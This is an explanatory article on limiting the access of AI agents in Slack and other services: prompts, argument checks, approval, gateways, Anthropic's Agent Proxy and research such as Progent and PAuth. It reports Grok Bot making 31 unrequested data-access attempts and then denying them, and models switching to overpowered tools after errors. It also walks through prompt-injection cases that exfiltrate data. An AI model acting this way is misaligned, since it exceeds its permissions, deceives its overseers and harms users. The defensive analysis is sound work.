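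The narrowing also has to match where the answer will appear. If an app searches with Maya's user token and no action_token, Slack may have no information about which channel the app will post in. The app could search all 462 conversations and then post the result in #support-intake with its bot token. A developer would need to prevent this in the app's own code.

The limits apply only to searches through this API. An agent with history scopes can still fetch messages from Maya's private channels directly, and an agent that retains an earlier answer can repeat it to a different audience. Slack forbids apps to store data they retrieve this way, but relies on developers to comply. The limits also don't cover other services. If the company keeps its payroll file in Google Drive, the agent's access to the file depends on its Drive credential, even when Nadia asks about it in Slack.

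## Where between the model and the data can a limit be enforced?

When Nadia's question leads the agent to the payroll file, the request passes through several programs before Google returns anything. The application's code turns the model's tool request into a call to Google, perhaps after asking a person to approve it. The call may then pass through a gateway, which sits between the agent and the services it uses and allows, blocks or logs each request. Finally, Google checks the token. A company can enforce a limit at any of these points, but the information available differs at each one.

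*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model can take account of the task, but it is easier to bypass than one close to the data, which may have only a valid token and a request to work with.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an invented calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation tells it to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then send an email. The program that runs the agent has enough information to refuse both actions, because the user asked only for a summary and the other instructions came from an invitation. The email tool's code has the recipient's address, so it can enforce a rule against outside recipients, but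 it can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. Without more information, it must either block all outside email or let this one through. The researchers therefore recommend combining several checks.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest place to set a limit is the prompt. Maya could write "Read only #support-intake and post only in #support-triage", and she could add rules that can't be set through scopes, such as leaving customers' illnesses out of the summary.

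Models often follow such instructions even under attack. Pluto Security tested Anthropic's Slack agent, and its guide, *Securing Claude Tag*, describes attempts to mislead the agent with instructions hidden in Slack messages, bug reports and project files. Claude refused all of them. Pluto still advises companies to assume that some attack will eventually succeed, because attackers can keep trying new wordings and a model doesn't always respond the same way.

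Maya's instruction is part of the same text as the customers' complaints, and no separate program compares the model's request with what she wrote. A good prompt can make a bad request less likely, but it can't stop one the model makes anyway. Surapani and colleagues say the same of training models to rank instructions by source. They consider it a useful first filter, but nobody can verify that it will withstand every attack, and it leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse an action.

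Pluto quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that custom instructions "are guidance, not an enforced guardrail". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic advises developers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to use a hook, a piece of code that runs before the tool does.

### The Grok Bot requests

The 31 unapproved requests by two Grok Bot agents, mentioned earlier, are a good test of what a person's refusal can achieve. The account comes from NewCore, which sells the gateway that blocked the requests and so had a commercial reason to publish it. NewCore had detailed records because its employees' agents use the same gateway.

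According to NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), the gateway held each request and notified the owner's phone. If the owner didn't approve within three minutes, the request expired. One employee began receiving notifications for requests nobody had made, so NewCore's researchers set up a second bot on another account. The bot's owner gave it real work once, approved each read for that call only, and declined every offer to continue unprompted.

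Both bots first tried to open a calendar about four hours after setup. One owner turned down the bot's offers of recurring check-ins four times in an afternoon, and the bot said it would stop offering. The next morning, the bot tried to access every application it had ever been connected to, including Gmail, Slack and GitHub. The requests came over five days, and none reached the data. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, a Romanian report citing the security publication Dark Reading, adds that all 31 requests were attempts to read, although the connected applications also allowed the bots to send email and post in Slack.

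When someone asked the bot about the requests, it said it had made none. Its chat history didn't show them either, so the gateway's log was the only record.

NewCore says the support team at xAI, its name for the bot's maker, attributed the requests to a built-in background check-in and confirmed that no setting could turn it off. During a check-in, the agent looks through connected services for tasks without being asked. xAI added a switch for administrators eight days after NewCore contacted support on 4 November, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The check-ins remain on by default. NewCore found no software vulnerability.

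This may not be a simple case of a model disobeying an order. UA.News says the employee told the agent four times not to act independently, whereas NewCore says the employee declined a feature that the bot offered in the chat. The platform's servers started the background activity separately, so the employee's refusal may have had no connection to the process that made the requests. In that case, even a perfectly obedient model wouldn't have helped.

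Token scopes and channel memberships wouldn't have helped much either. The bots were using connections that employees had set up, and NewCore says such reads normally go through. The gateway didn't need to recognise anything suspicious, because its policy was to hold the calls until a person approved them. Few companies would want a policy that strict for everything an agent does.

### Tools, arguments and results

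The application's developer controls the next set of limits, because the developer's code gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels:

1. Tool inventory: which tools the model has.
2. Invocation: whether the current step needs the tool that the model chose.
3. Argument: the details of the call, such as the channel, recipient or amount.
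4. Data: how much of the result goes back to the model.
5. Delegation: how much access a second agent receives when the first passes on part of the job.

Maya's agent needs a tool to read a channel and another to post a message. If the developer provides only those two, a hidden instruction to upload a file fails because the application has no code for that request. But the posting tool can still post wherever the token allows. If the tools come from someone else's MCP server, new ones can also be added without the developer's involvement. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a new approval whenever a server adds a tool or changes a tool's description.

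At the invocation level, the developer can make tools available only when they are needed. For the morning summary, ordinary code could fetch the complaints from #support-intake and then start the model with just the posting tool, so the model would never choose which channel to read. This is easy for a fixed job. Research systems that set permissions for each task attempt something similar for unplanned requests.

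Checks on arguments can ensure that Maya's agent posts only in #support-triage, a restriction that Slack's scopes couldn't express. Before each request reaches Slack, the developer's code can compare its channel identifier with that of #support-triage and refuse the request if the two differ.

The same method works for recipients and amounts. The finance team's agent could refuse any refund above £200, or any payment to an account other than the customer's own. But calls that pass individually can still do harm together. A check that considers only one call at a time would allow ten refunds of £190, which total £1,900. Checking the channel also doesn't ensure that the message is appropriate, since the agent could post another customer's contract terms in the right channel.

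Limits on results reduce what the model can leak. By default, Slack may return 100 messages when the agent needs only this morning's complaints. The developer's code could discard the rest and remove phone numbers before passing the text to the model. The model then couldn't put those numbers in a summary or a malicious link. But automatic removal sometimes misses a number or deletes something Maya's team needs.

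Delegation can undo these precautions. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. To prevent this, the developer must pass the original task's limit on to the second agent, preferably in its credential.

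All these checks work only if the request passes through the developer's code. Many agents can also write and run their own programs. If one of those programs can read the token, it can contact Slack directly and skip the developer's checks.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop a harmful action that nobody thought to write a rule against. A developer or administrator decides which actions need approval, and the software holds each one until someone answers. NewCore refuses the action if nobody answers within three minutes. That works well for actions nobody requested, but a useful job could also fail overnight while its owner is asleep.

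Surapani and colleagues criticise approval prompts that ask only "Allow this action?", because the person can't tell what authority they are lending. They propose showing the operation, the destination, the details of the call, the kinds of data involved and the material that led to the request. The person could then approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. Maya would probably approve "Allow the agent to send a message?" without much thought. She would be much more careful if the prompt showed that the agent would copy text from #support-triage to #support-intake after reading a customer's complaint.

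Even good prompts become less useful when there are too many. Suppose the agent handles 60 complaints a day and asks once before reading each one and again before posting it. Maya would get 120 prompts a day, nearly all for things she wants it to do, and would soon approve them without reading them. People also tend to choose "remember my approval" if the software offers it, which removes the check altogether.

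Surapani and colleagues suggest reserving approval for actions with serious consequences, including external messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Low-risk reads would need only a narrow token and a log. This would spare Maya most of her prompts, but it might also have let through some of Grok Bot's 31 requests, since they were all reads. NewCore recommends requiring approval by default for potentially risky actions when nobody is present. If the two rules were combined, Maya's agent could read freely while answering her but would need approval to start reading by itself at night. Surapani and colleagues say researchers still don't know how many prompts people can handle before they stop paying attention.

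Approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. In Claude Tag, a guest can't approve a tool or permission request, and Anthropic says nothing happens if a guest clicks "approve".

The software must also enforce approval, because a model that asks permission for one action can skip asking for another. In Pluto Security's attack tests, Claude asked the real requester to confirm before it posted messages or changed code. But when a channel member asked it to post a note every day, it set up the recurring job immediately. Claude Tag had no setting that required the requester or a second person to approve the job.

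### Agent Proxy and the missing key

A gateway or network proxy runs outside the agent's application, so a company's security team or a vendor can control it without relying on the developer. It can block requests to a destination, pause a call for approval and keep a log that the agent can't edit. It can also hold the credentials, so the agent has no token it could use to skip the developer's checks.

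Anthropic's Claude Tag does this through a component called Agent Proxy. Anthropic describes the path of a request as follows:

1. Someone tags Claude in a channel, and the work begins in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that Slack thread. The credentials an administrator has provided stay in a separate store.
2. Claude, or a program it has written, sends a request from the sandbox to an outside system, such as the company's ticket database.
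3. Agent Proxy compares the destination with the rules that apply to the channel.
4. If a rule includes a credential for that destination, the proxy takes it from the store, attaches it and forwards the request. If the rules allow the destination without a credential, the request goes without one. The proxy blocks everything else.
5. The result returns to the sandbox, and Claude posts its answer in the thread.

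Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the credential, so a hidden instruction to reveal it can't succeed. OpenClaw shows the danger of the opposite arrangement. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning by penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that users had accidentally exposed OpenClaw control pages to the internet. An outsider could use such a page to read the agent's whole configuration file, including its bot tokens and OAuth secrets.

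According to Anthropic, administrators can limit a Claude Tag credential to one host, one section of a site or read-only requests. They can also confine it to one channel, so that no request from another channel's sandbox can carry it. But the first credential someone adds for a service on the main connectors page applies to all of Slack as soon as they save it. To keep a finance credential out of other channels from the start, the administrator has to add it another way, such as from the finance channel's page. That channel should also be private.

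Pluto tested the blocking in July 2026 by asking Claude to contact a web page that Pluto controlled but the rules didn't allow. The proxy refused the request and logged the destination, the Slack channel and the user. This was one company's test of a few destinations, but Pluto confirmed the refusal from the log without relying on Claude's account.

Anthropic documents several exceptions to the rule that the proxy blocks any host an administrator hasn't allowed:

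- GitHub: requests to this code-hosting service go through a separate proxy, which limits them mainly to the repositories an administrator has granted. Claude may still be able to copy public repositories that nobody granted, without a credential.
- Default hosts: a new environment can already reach a documented set of developer sites and package registries, which distribute software components. Administrators can choose a stricter setting.
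- Allow-all: an administrator can enter an asterisk to permit every host. The proxy adds no credential to requests allowed this way and still blocks private and internal network addresses.
- Web search: searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside the proxy's rules, and administrators can't turn them off for channels. Claude can therefore read text from a page in its search results even when the proxy won't let it open the page.
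- Self-hosted environments: a company can run the sessions on machines inside its own network. These sessions don't follow the same path, and Claude can't use the connectors that an administrator has added.

A more basic weakness is that an agent behind a proxy can send data to any domain on the allowed list, as Anthropic warns in its advice on running Claude Code securely. EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack both sent stolen data through domains that the software already trusted. If an administrator allows a file-sharing site so that Claude can download one document, an attacker may be able to use the same site to receive other documents.

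Claude can also misuse a credential without having it. Suppose an administrator gives #support-triage a credential that can edit tickets. If a complaint leads Claude to close every open ticket, the requests go to a permitted host, and the proxy attaches the credential to each one. The proxy has no information about whether Maya wanted the tickets closed. Limiting the credential to read-only requests would prevent this, but then Claude couldn't close a ticket when she asked.

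A company can reinforce a gateway by having its services accept requests only from the gateway's network address, so that a stolen token wouldn't work from a thief's computer. This protection is weak with Claude Tag. Pluto points out that Anthropic's services share a range of addresses, so a company that admits the range also admits traffic unrelated to its own agent.

### The checks at Slack

A request that gets through every earlier layer still has to pass Slack's checks on the token's scopes and the channel's membership. The company using the bot decides which scopes to approve and which channels the bot joins. Slack applies the checks to any program that presents the token, including one that bypasses the developer's code or one that a thief runs on another computer.

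Their weakness is that they take little of the task into account. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope for sending email doesn't specify a recipient or a purpose, and that the service receiving a request often has information only about the credential's holder. Slack can check whether Maya's agent may read #support-triage, but not whether answering her question required reading it.

The type of token determines how much of the limit the earlier layers must enforce. With a bot token, Slack's membership check enforces much of it. With Maya's user token and all four history scopes, the developer's code or a gateway must keep the agent to two of her 462 conversations. If that check fails, Slack won't block requests for the others.

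An agent's vendor can also add its own channel limits to Slack's. In Claude Tag, an administrator can turn the agent off everywhere and then on in chosen channels. If an employee mentions it in a channel where it is off, such as #pay-review, it replies only that it is disabled there. Administrators can also block channels by name pattern, such as any name containing "-confidential-". Both controls help when colleagues gradually invite a bot into more channels.

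Anthropic warns that the name patterns are unreliable in some large Slack installations with several workspaces, and the channel switches don't cover one-to-one messages from people with connected Claude accounts. Both controls are also part of Anthropic's software, so if someone has added the bot to #pay-review, Slack treats it as a member even while the switch is off. Anyone who obtained the bot's token could use that membership and bypass the switch.

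### Permissions that no administrator can grant

Organisation-wide rules can restrict the access that people may give an agent, so the limit applies before the agent makes any request. Microsoft Entra, the service that manages accounts and permissions for Microsoft's business customers, has a type of identity for AI agents called Entra Agent ID. Microsoft blocks certain powerful roles and permissions for these identities, even if an administrator consents.

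| | Refused to agents | Available to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative roles | Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator, User Administrator | Teams Administrator, Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator, Global Reader |
| Microsoft Graph permissions | Application.ReadWrite.All, RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All, User.ReadWrite.All, Directory.AccessAsUser.All | User.Read.All, Mail.Read, Files.Read |

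The refused permissions would give an agent power over the organisation's accounts and rules. For example, User.ReadWrite.All would let it change every user account, and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All would let it assign administrative roles, perhaps to another identity it controlled. Microsoft says it blocks such access because it designed its most powerful functions for human administrators who would use them carefully.

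This is one of the few limits that a customer can't remove by mistake. Even an administrator who is rushed or deceived by an attacker can't approve the permission. But a company with a good reason for an exception can't get one either. Microsoft also doesn't let agents have custom roles, so a company can't create a narrower role when none of the built-in ones fits.

The limit is less strict than Microsoft's description suggests. Microsoft says agents can have only lower-privileged roles, such as one for reading, but its list of available roles includes those that administer a whole organisation's Teams, email and SharePoint services. None of the four refused permissions in the table is specifically for reading messages. The rules make it harder for an agent to take over the company's accounts, but an administrator who wants to keep Maya's agent out of the finance team's channel needs a different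 limit.

The restrictions apply to agent identities, so an agent that a developer registers as an ordinary app may well not be covered. Agents can also inherit permissions from a shared template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. An administrator approves a permission once for every agent made from the blueprint, which saves work but means that one careless approval gives them all extra access.

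### Which layer stops which failure

Suppose Maya's agent has a bot token and belongs to #support-intake and #support-triage. A customer's complaint could mislead the model into taking an action Maya doesn't want. The model could accidentally choose the wrong channel for a summary. A thief could also copy the Slack token and use it from another computer. The table applies when the company has set up each layer sensibly and the agent can't bypass the developer's code or the gateway.

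| Layer | Misled model | Wrong channel | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Makes a bad request less likely | Makes a mistake less likely | No effect |
| List of tools | Stops actions for which the agent has no tool | No effect if the posting tool accepts any channel | No effect |
| Checks on arguments | Stops forbidden channels, recipients and amounts, but not harmful text in a permitted message | Stops it if the code allows only #support-triage | No effect |
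| Human approval | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices | No effect, because the thief doesn't ask |
| Gateway or network proxy | Stops forbidden destinations and calls, but not misuse of permitted ones | Stops it only if the gateway checks the channel as well as the host | Can keep the token out of the agent's sandbox, but can't by itself stop someone who already has a copy |
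| Token scopes | Stop kinds of action that the token doesn't cover | No effect if chat:write covers both channels | Limit the thief to the same kinds of action |
| Slack's membership check | Stops reads from channels the bot hasn't joined | Stops posts in private channels the bot hasn't joined, but not a mix-up between its own two | Limits the thief's reads to the bot's channels, unless the scopes allow more |
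| Organisation-wide identity rules | Stop actions that need a role or permission refused to all agents | No effect | Deny the thief those same roles and permissions |

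## Can an agent's access be narrowed for each task?

Someone chooses an agent's scopes when installing it, and the same scopes then apply to every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. An attacker can exploit the unneeded access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

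A token that could read only the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix broken code, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another repository.

Maya's agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it doesn't need access to #support-triage to count the morning's complaints. The company could request a narrower token for each task, or keep the existing token and limit its use with temporary rules.

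### Asking for one channel and one action

Two extensions to OAuth let an app request narrower access than a scope describes. One, the resource indicator, names the service where the app will use the token, so the issuing server can make the token valid only there, as Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. If one login server issues tokens for both a company's ticket system and its payroll system, a stolen token that is valid only for the ticket system won't work in the payroll system. It can still do as much in the ticket system as it could without the restriction.

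Rich Authorization Requests go further by letting the app describe the access it wants in a structured form. Maya's agent could ask for permission to read one channel by sending this in a field named authorization_details:

```json
[{
  "type": "channel_messages",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "support-intake"
}]
```

The type "channel_messages" is a made-up example, because each service has to define its own types. A second entry could allow posting only in #support-triage, a limit that Slack's chat:write scope can't set.

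Neither Slack nor Microsoft appears to accept such a request for channel messages today. In both companies' standard instructions, an app requests permissions by name and has no field for structured details. Each Microsoft token works for only one service, however, which has the same effect as a resource indicator.

Even if both companies adopted the extension, it would suit some tasks badly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each call with different details would need its own grant, so the user would again have to confirm every step. Some details also aren't known when the task begins. If Maya asks the agent to post in whichever channel dealt with a customer last time, nobody can name that channel in the request until the agent has found it.

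### Progent's changing policy

Several research systems leave the token as it is and derive a temporary policy from the user's request. One is *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), first released in April 2025 and revised in May 2026. A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them, such as a particular recipient. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy and refuses any that no rule allows.

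In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. A language model reads the request, before the agent has opened any email, and writes a policy that allows only a search for that message.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted in Slack. The model proposes three more tools, for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and sending a Slack message. Because this adds permissions, someone has to approve it.
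3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient, and the limit takes effect at once because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries, but the policy doesn't allow it to send email, so the call fails. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

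The hidden instruction could also fool the model that writes the policy, which might then propose adding permission to send email. Progent therefore gives every proposed policy to a solver, a program that checks logical statements. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

P′ can't allow any call that P didn't. The solver doesn't interpret the emails, so no wording in them can get around this limit.

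Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. The attack rates fell this far even though the experiment automatically approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

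Most of the protection came from the policy written at the start of the task. When that policy stayed fixed throughout, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. This is encouraging for an agent like Maya's because the request usually specifies both channels.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest. Stronger models resist more attacks by themselves, which leaves fewer for the policy to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

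Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only permitted calls. A policy for Maya's summary has to allow a post in #support-triage, and the agent could put a malicious link in that post. A rule could forbid links, but someone would have to anticipate that attack.

### PAuth puts the check at the service

Progent runs alongside the agent, so an attacker who copied the Slack token could use it without going through Progent. In PAuth, Sharma and colleagues put the check in the service that receives the call. They assume that an attacker may have taken over the agent completely.

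Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000. With OAuth, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. PAuth works like this:

1. The user signs the text of the task electronically, so the agent can't alter it, and both the card company and the bank receive a copy.
2. At the bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. It sees the task and a description of the available tools, but no emails or web pages that could contain hidden instructions.
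3. Ordinary code extracts from that program the one transfer the bank should expect: to the card account, for a quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent can't change it.
5. The bank calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and accepts a transfer of $300 to the card account. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, the bank asks the user first.

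The researchers tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 harmful calls, which changed an amount or a recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth allowed every ordinary task and blocked every harmful call unless the user approved it, so a user who approved the request without reading it would still have let the attack through. Of the 100 ordinary tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, and the user did not have to approve each call.

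PAuth suits payments better than summaries because a bank can calculate a quarter of $1,200, but Slack can't predict the wording of a summary that a model hasn't written yet. PAuth treats such text as a value that nothing can match, so as designed it would presumably ask Maya to approve each summary before Slack accepted it. That would stop a malicious link if she noticed it, but she would have to respond to a prompt every morning.

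Every service involved also has to adopt the system, run a language model and receive the text of the user's task. If Maya's request named a customer with a medical complaint, each service that checked the request would learn about the complaint. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't seen.

### Choosing among existing scopes

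*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents that work in people's online accounts. Using the OAuth scopes that services already have, the system works out which scopes include others, finds the set that covers the agent's plan with the least access, and asks the user to approve it.

A task may have no single narrowest set of permissions, so the best choice depends on how the designers weigh different risks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task without either being broader than the other. In Google Drive, for example, drive.file is narrower if Maya worries most about leaks, because it covers only the files she picks, but drive.readonly is narrower if she worries most about damage, because it prevents changes.

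*Incomparable Minima* adds that Microsoft's ranking of its permissions can't always settle such cases, because it sometimes gives both candidates the same level. A program that minimises a score will still return one of them, and the person approving it may not learn that there was another option.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that limits permissions before the agent reads the project's contents. A language model uses the user's request and a list of the project's files to predict which permissions the whole task will need. The main agent and any helper agents each get permissions within that limit, and separate code checks every call they make. Because the limit is set first, text inside the files can't influence it, but file names could, and an outsider may have chosen some of them.

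Giving an agent a broad token that expires quickly or works only a few times may not prevent misuse, since a malicious call often takes only a second. *AgentCap* (2026) tested this approach against its own system in a small, controlled comparison. The *AgentCap* system blocked all three malicious calls in a workflow and let the intended work finish, while a system that limited only the time and number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out.

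### Do models choose the less powerful tool?

All these systems restrict the agent from outside. They would matter less if models reliably chose the narrowest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, health care and databases.

Each task comes with six tools that can complete it. Three are ordinary, and the other three have more power than the task needs. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can go through the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and the test counts a failure if the agent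 uses a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models failed on more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed most often, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed on less than 10%.

Errors made the models much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 more tasks, and after trying two in another 35. The same could happen in Slack if heavy load briefly kept a service from returning a channel's messages. An agent that also had a tool for searching all of Maya's conversations might use that tool when it only needed to wait and try again.

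Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using unnecessary power. After such training, one small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of using unnecessary power rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Most of the tasks are harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would still carry them out. Training aimed directly at unnecessary power worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

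### Labelling the tools

A simpler remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by running the same 544 tasks on eight models. The study added a label to each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The direct database tool, for example, was labelled "administer" with a cost of 8. Nothing enforced the labels, so the models could ignore them.

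The researchers compared five conditions: no help, the labels, an instruction to use the least power necessary, the labels and instruction together, and an irrelevant label giving each tool's typical response time. In every condition, the first call to each ordinary tool failed and a repeated call succeeded. The table leaves out the irrelevant label, which didn't significantly reduce failures on any model.

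| Model | Powerful tool too soon: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
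| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels worked less well than the columns on the left suggest. On four of the models, they mostly led the agent to try each of the three ordinary tools once before using a powerful one, even though retrying any of the three would have worked. In one task about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without help switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it switched after three errors. With both labels and the instruction to retry first, it called the same ordinary tool again and finished the task.

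Claude's rates, by contrast, were low because in most tasks it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but someone still has to do the task. Llama often called tools that didn't exist, so part of its apparent improvement came from failing to finish tasks.

The labels were also unusually good, since their costs perfectly separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones. Real labels would contain mistakes. On the two smaller Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, but this also suggests that a model might follow a wrong label. A company would have to prevent outsiders from editing the labels.

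Both studies used simulated tools, and by late 2026 stronger models had replaced most of the models they tested. Newer models may choose better, but a company that relies on a model's choices would have to test them again with each new model. Withholding a permission restricts every model in the same way.

### A price for extra access

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a design called elastic least privilege, which combines visible costs with enforcement. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each loan expires after a while and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent uses less of the budget if it returns a permission early.

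The price depends partly on how much power the permission gives. The researchers suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading private data, reading untrusted text, and sending data out or changing something. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent would have, the multiplier is

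s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

With one of the three abilities, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. The system always refuses to grant the third.

An ability also still counts after the loan expires, because the agent may remember what it read. It stops counting only when the session ends and the system discards the agent's working memory. This closes a loophole in simpler temporary permissions, where an agent could read a secret, give up its access and then request permission to send a message.

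But Maya's agent needs all three abilities, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid the job she wants it to do. Her company's security team would have to define a less strict rule.

Nobody has tested the whole design. The labelling experiment partly supports its central idea because models responded to visible costs, although they often only postponed the expensive choice. A budget might work better because the system enforces it. The agent would need instructions or training to conserve the budget, since a language model has no built-in incentive to do so.

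### Unclear and manipulated requests

The main objection to setting permissions for each task is that people don't write requests precisely enough. If Maya types "let everyone know about the delivery problem", she might mean her team in #support-triage, all employees, or the customers who complained. If the model grants too little access, the agent can't finish the work, and if it grants too much, a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse the extra permission.

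Sharma and colleagues reply that unclear language and excessive permission are separate problems. Even if a user clearly asks an agent to transfer exactly $100 to Bob, OAuth still lets it transfer any amount to anyone. When a task is unclear, they suggest that the agent restate it and ask the user to confirm.

That answers the claim that task-based permissions are pointless, but it makes the user responsible for catching the mistake. PAuth's guarantee depends on the user reading every task carefully before submitting it. Maya might well do this for a £5,000 refund, but she is less likely to do it for her fourth summary of the week.

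Manipulation is a harder problem in a shared channel than in most of the tests. Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that only the material the agent reads later is suspect. But if a colleague has pasted a customer's email into a thread and Maya tells the agent to "do what this asks", her genuine request lets the customer choose the agent's actions.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that a user's explicit request and the text of a document deserve different levels of trust, and shouldn't have the same power to determine a destination or widen access. In their system, IntentCap, a model proposes short-lived permissions, and ordinary code validates them before the agent can change anything. In Maya's thread, the customer's email could then supply an order number without determining who receives the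 company's reply. If Maya did want the agent to reply to an address in the email, the system would have to ask her.

A bad guess does limited harm if the temporary policy can only remove access that the token already gives. Progent lets a company add permanent rules that no task's policy can override, and Slack's own checks still apply. If a model wrote a policy that was too broad for Maya's bot, the bot could still read only its two channels. With her user token and all four history scopes, the same mistake would expose 462 conversations. Per-task permissions therefore add useful protection to a narrow token, but relying on them to make a broad token safe is risky.

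### What the narrowing costs

A company trying one of these systems should measure how often it refuses legitimate work. The published results are good, but they come mostly from test tasks that researchers wrote with a clear goal and a known correct answer. Maya's team could run the system for a few weeks in a mode that records refusals without enforcing them, then count how many would have blocked legitimate work.

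Delay also adds up. Progent uses a model once to write the first policy. After each tool call, it asks a model whether the policy might need to change and, if so, asks again for the new version. A task with ten tool calls could therefore need up to

1 + (2 × 10) = 21

extra calls to a model. That hardly matters for an overnight report, but it might annoy someone waiting in Slack for a short answer.

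Approving permission changes still takes people's attention. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes added permissions and needed approval. If Maya's agent proposed one change for each of 60 complaints a day, that rate would give her about four prompts instead of 120, few enough that she could reasonably be expected to read them. Still, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were probably correct, so a more useful figure would be how often people refuse requests that they should refuse. A company could measure this by occasionally sending its staff harmless fake requests.

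## How are agents' tokens stolen, traced and withdrawn?

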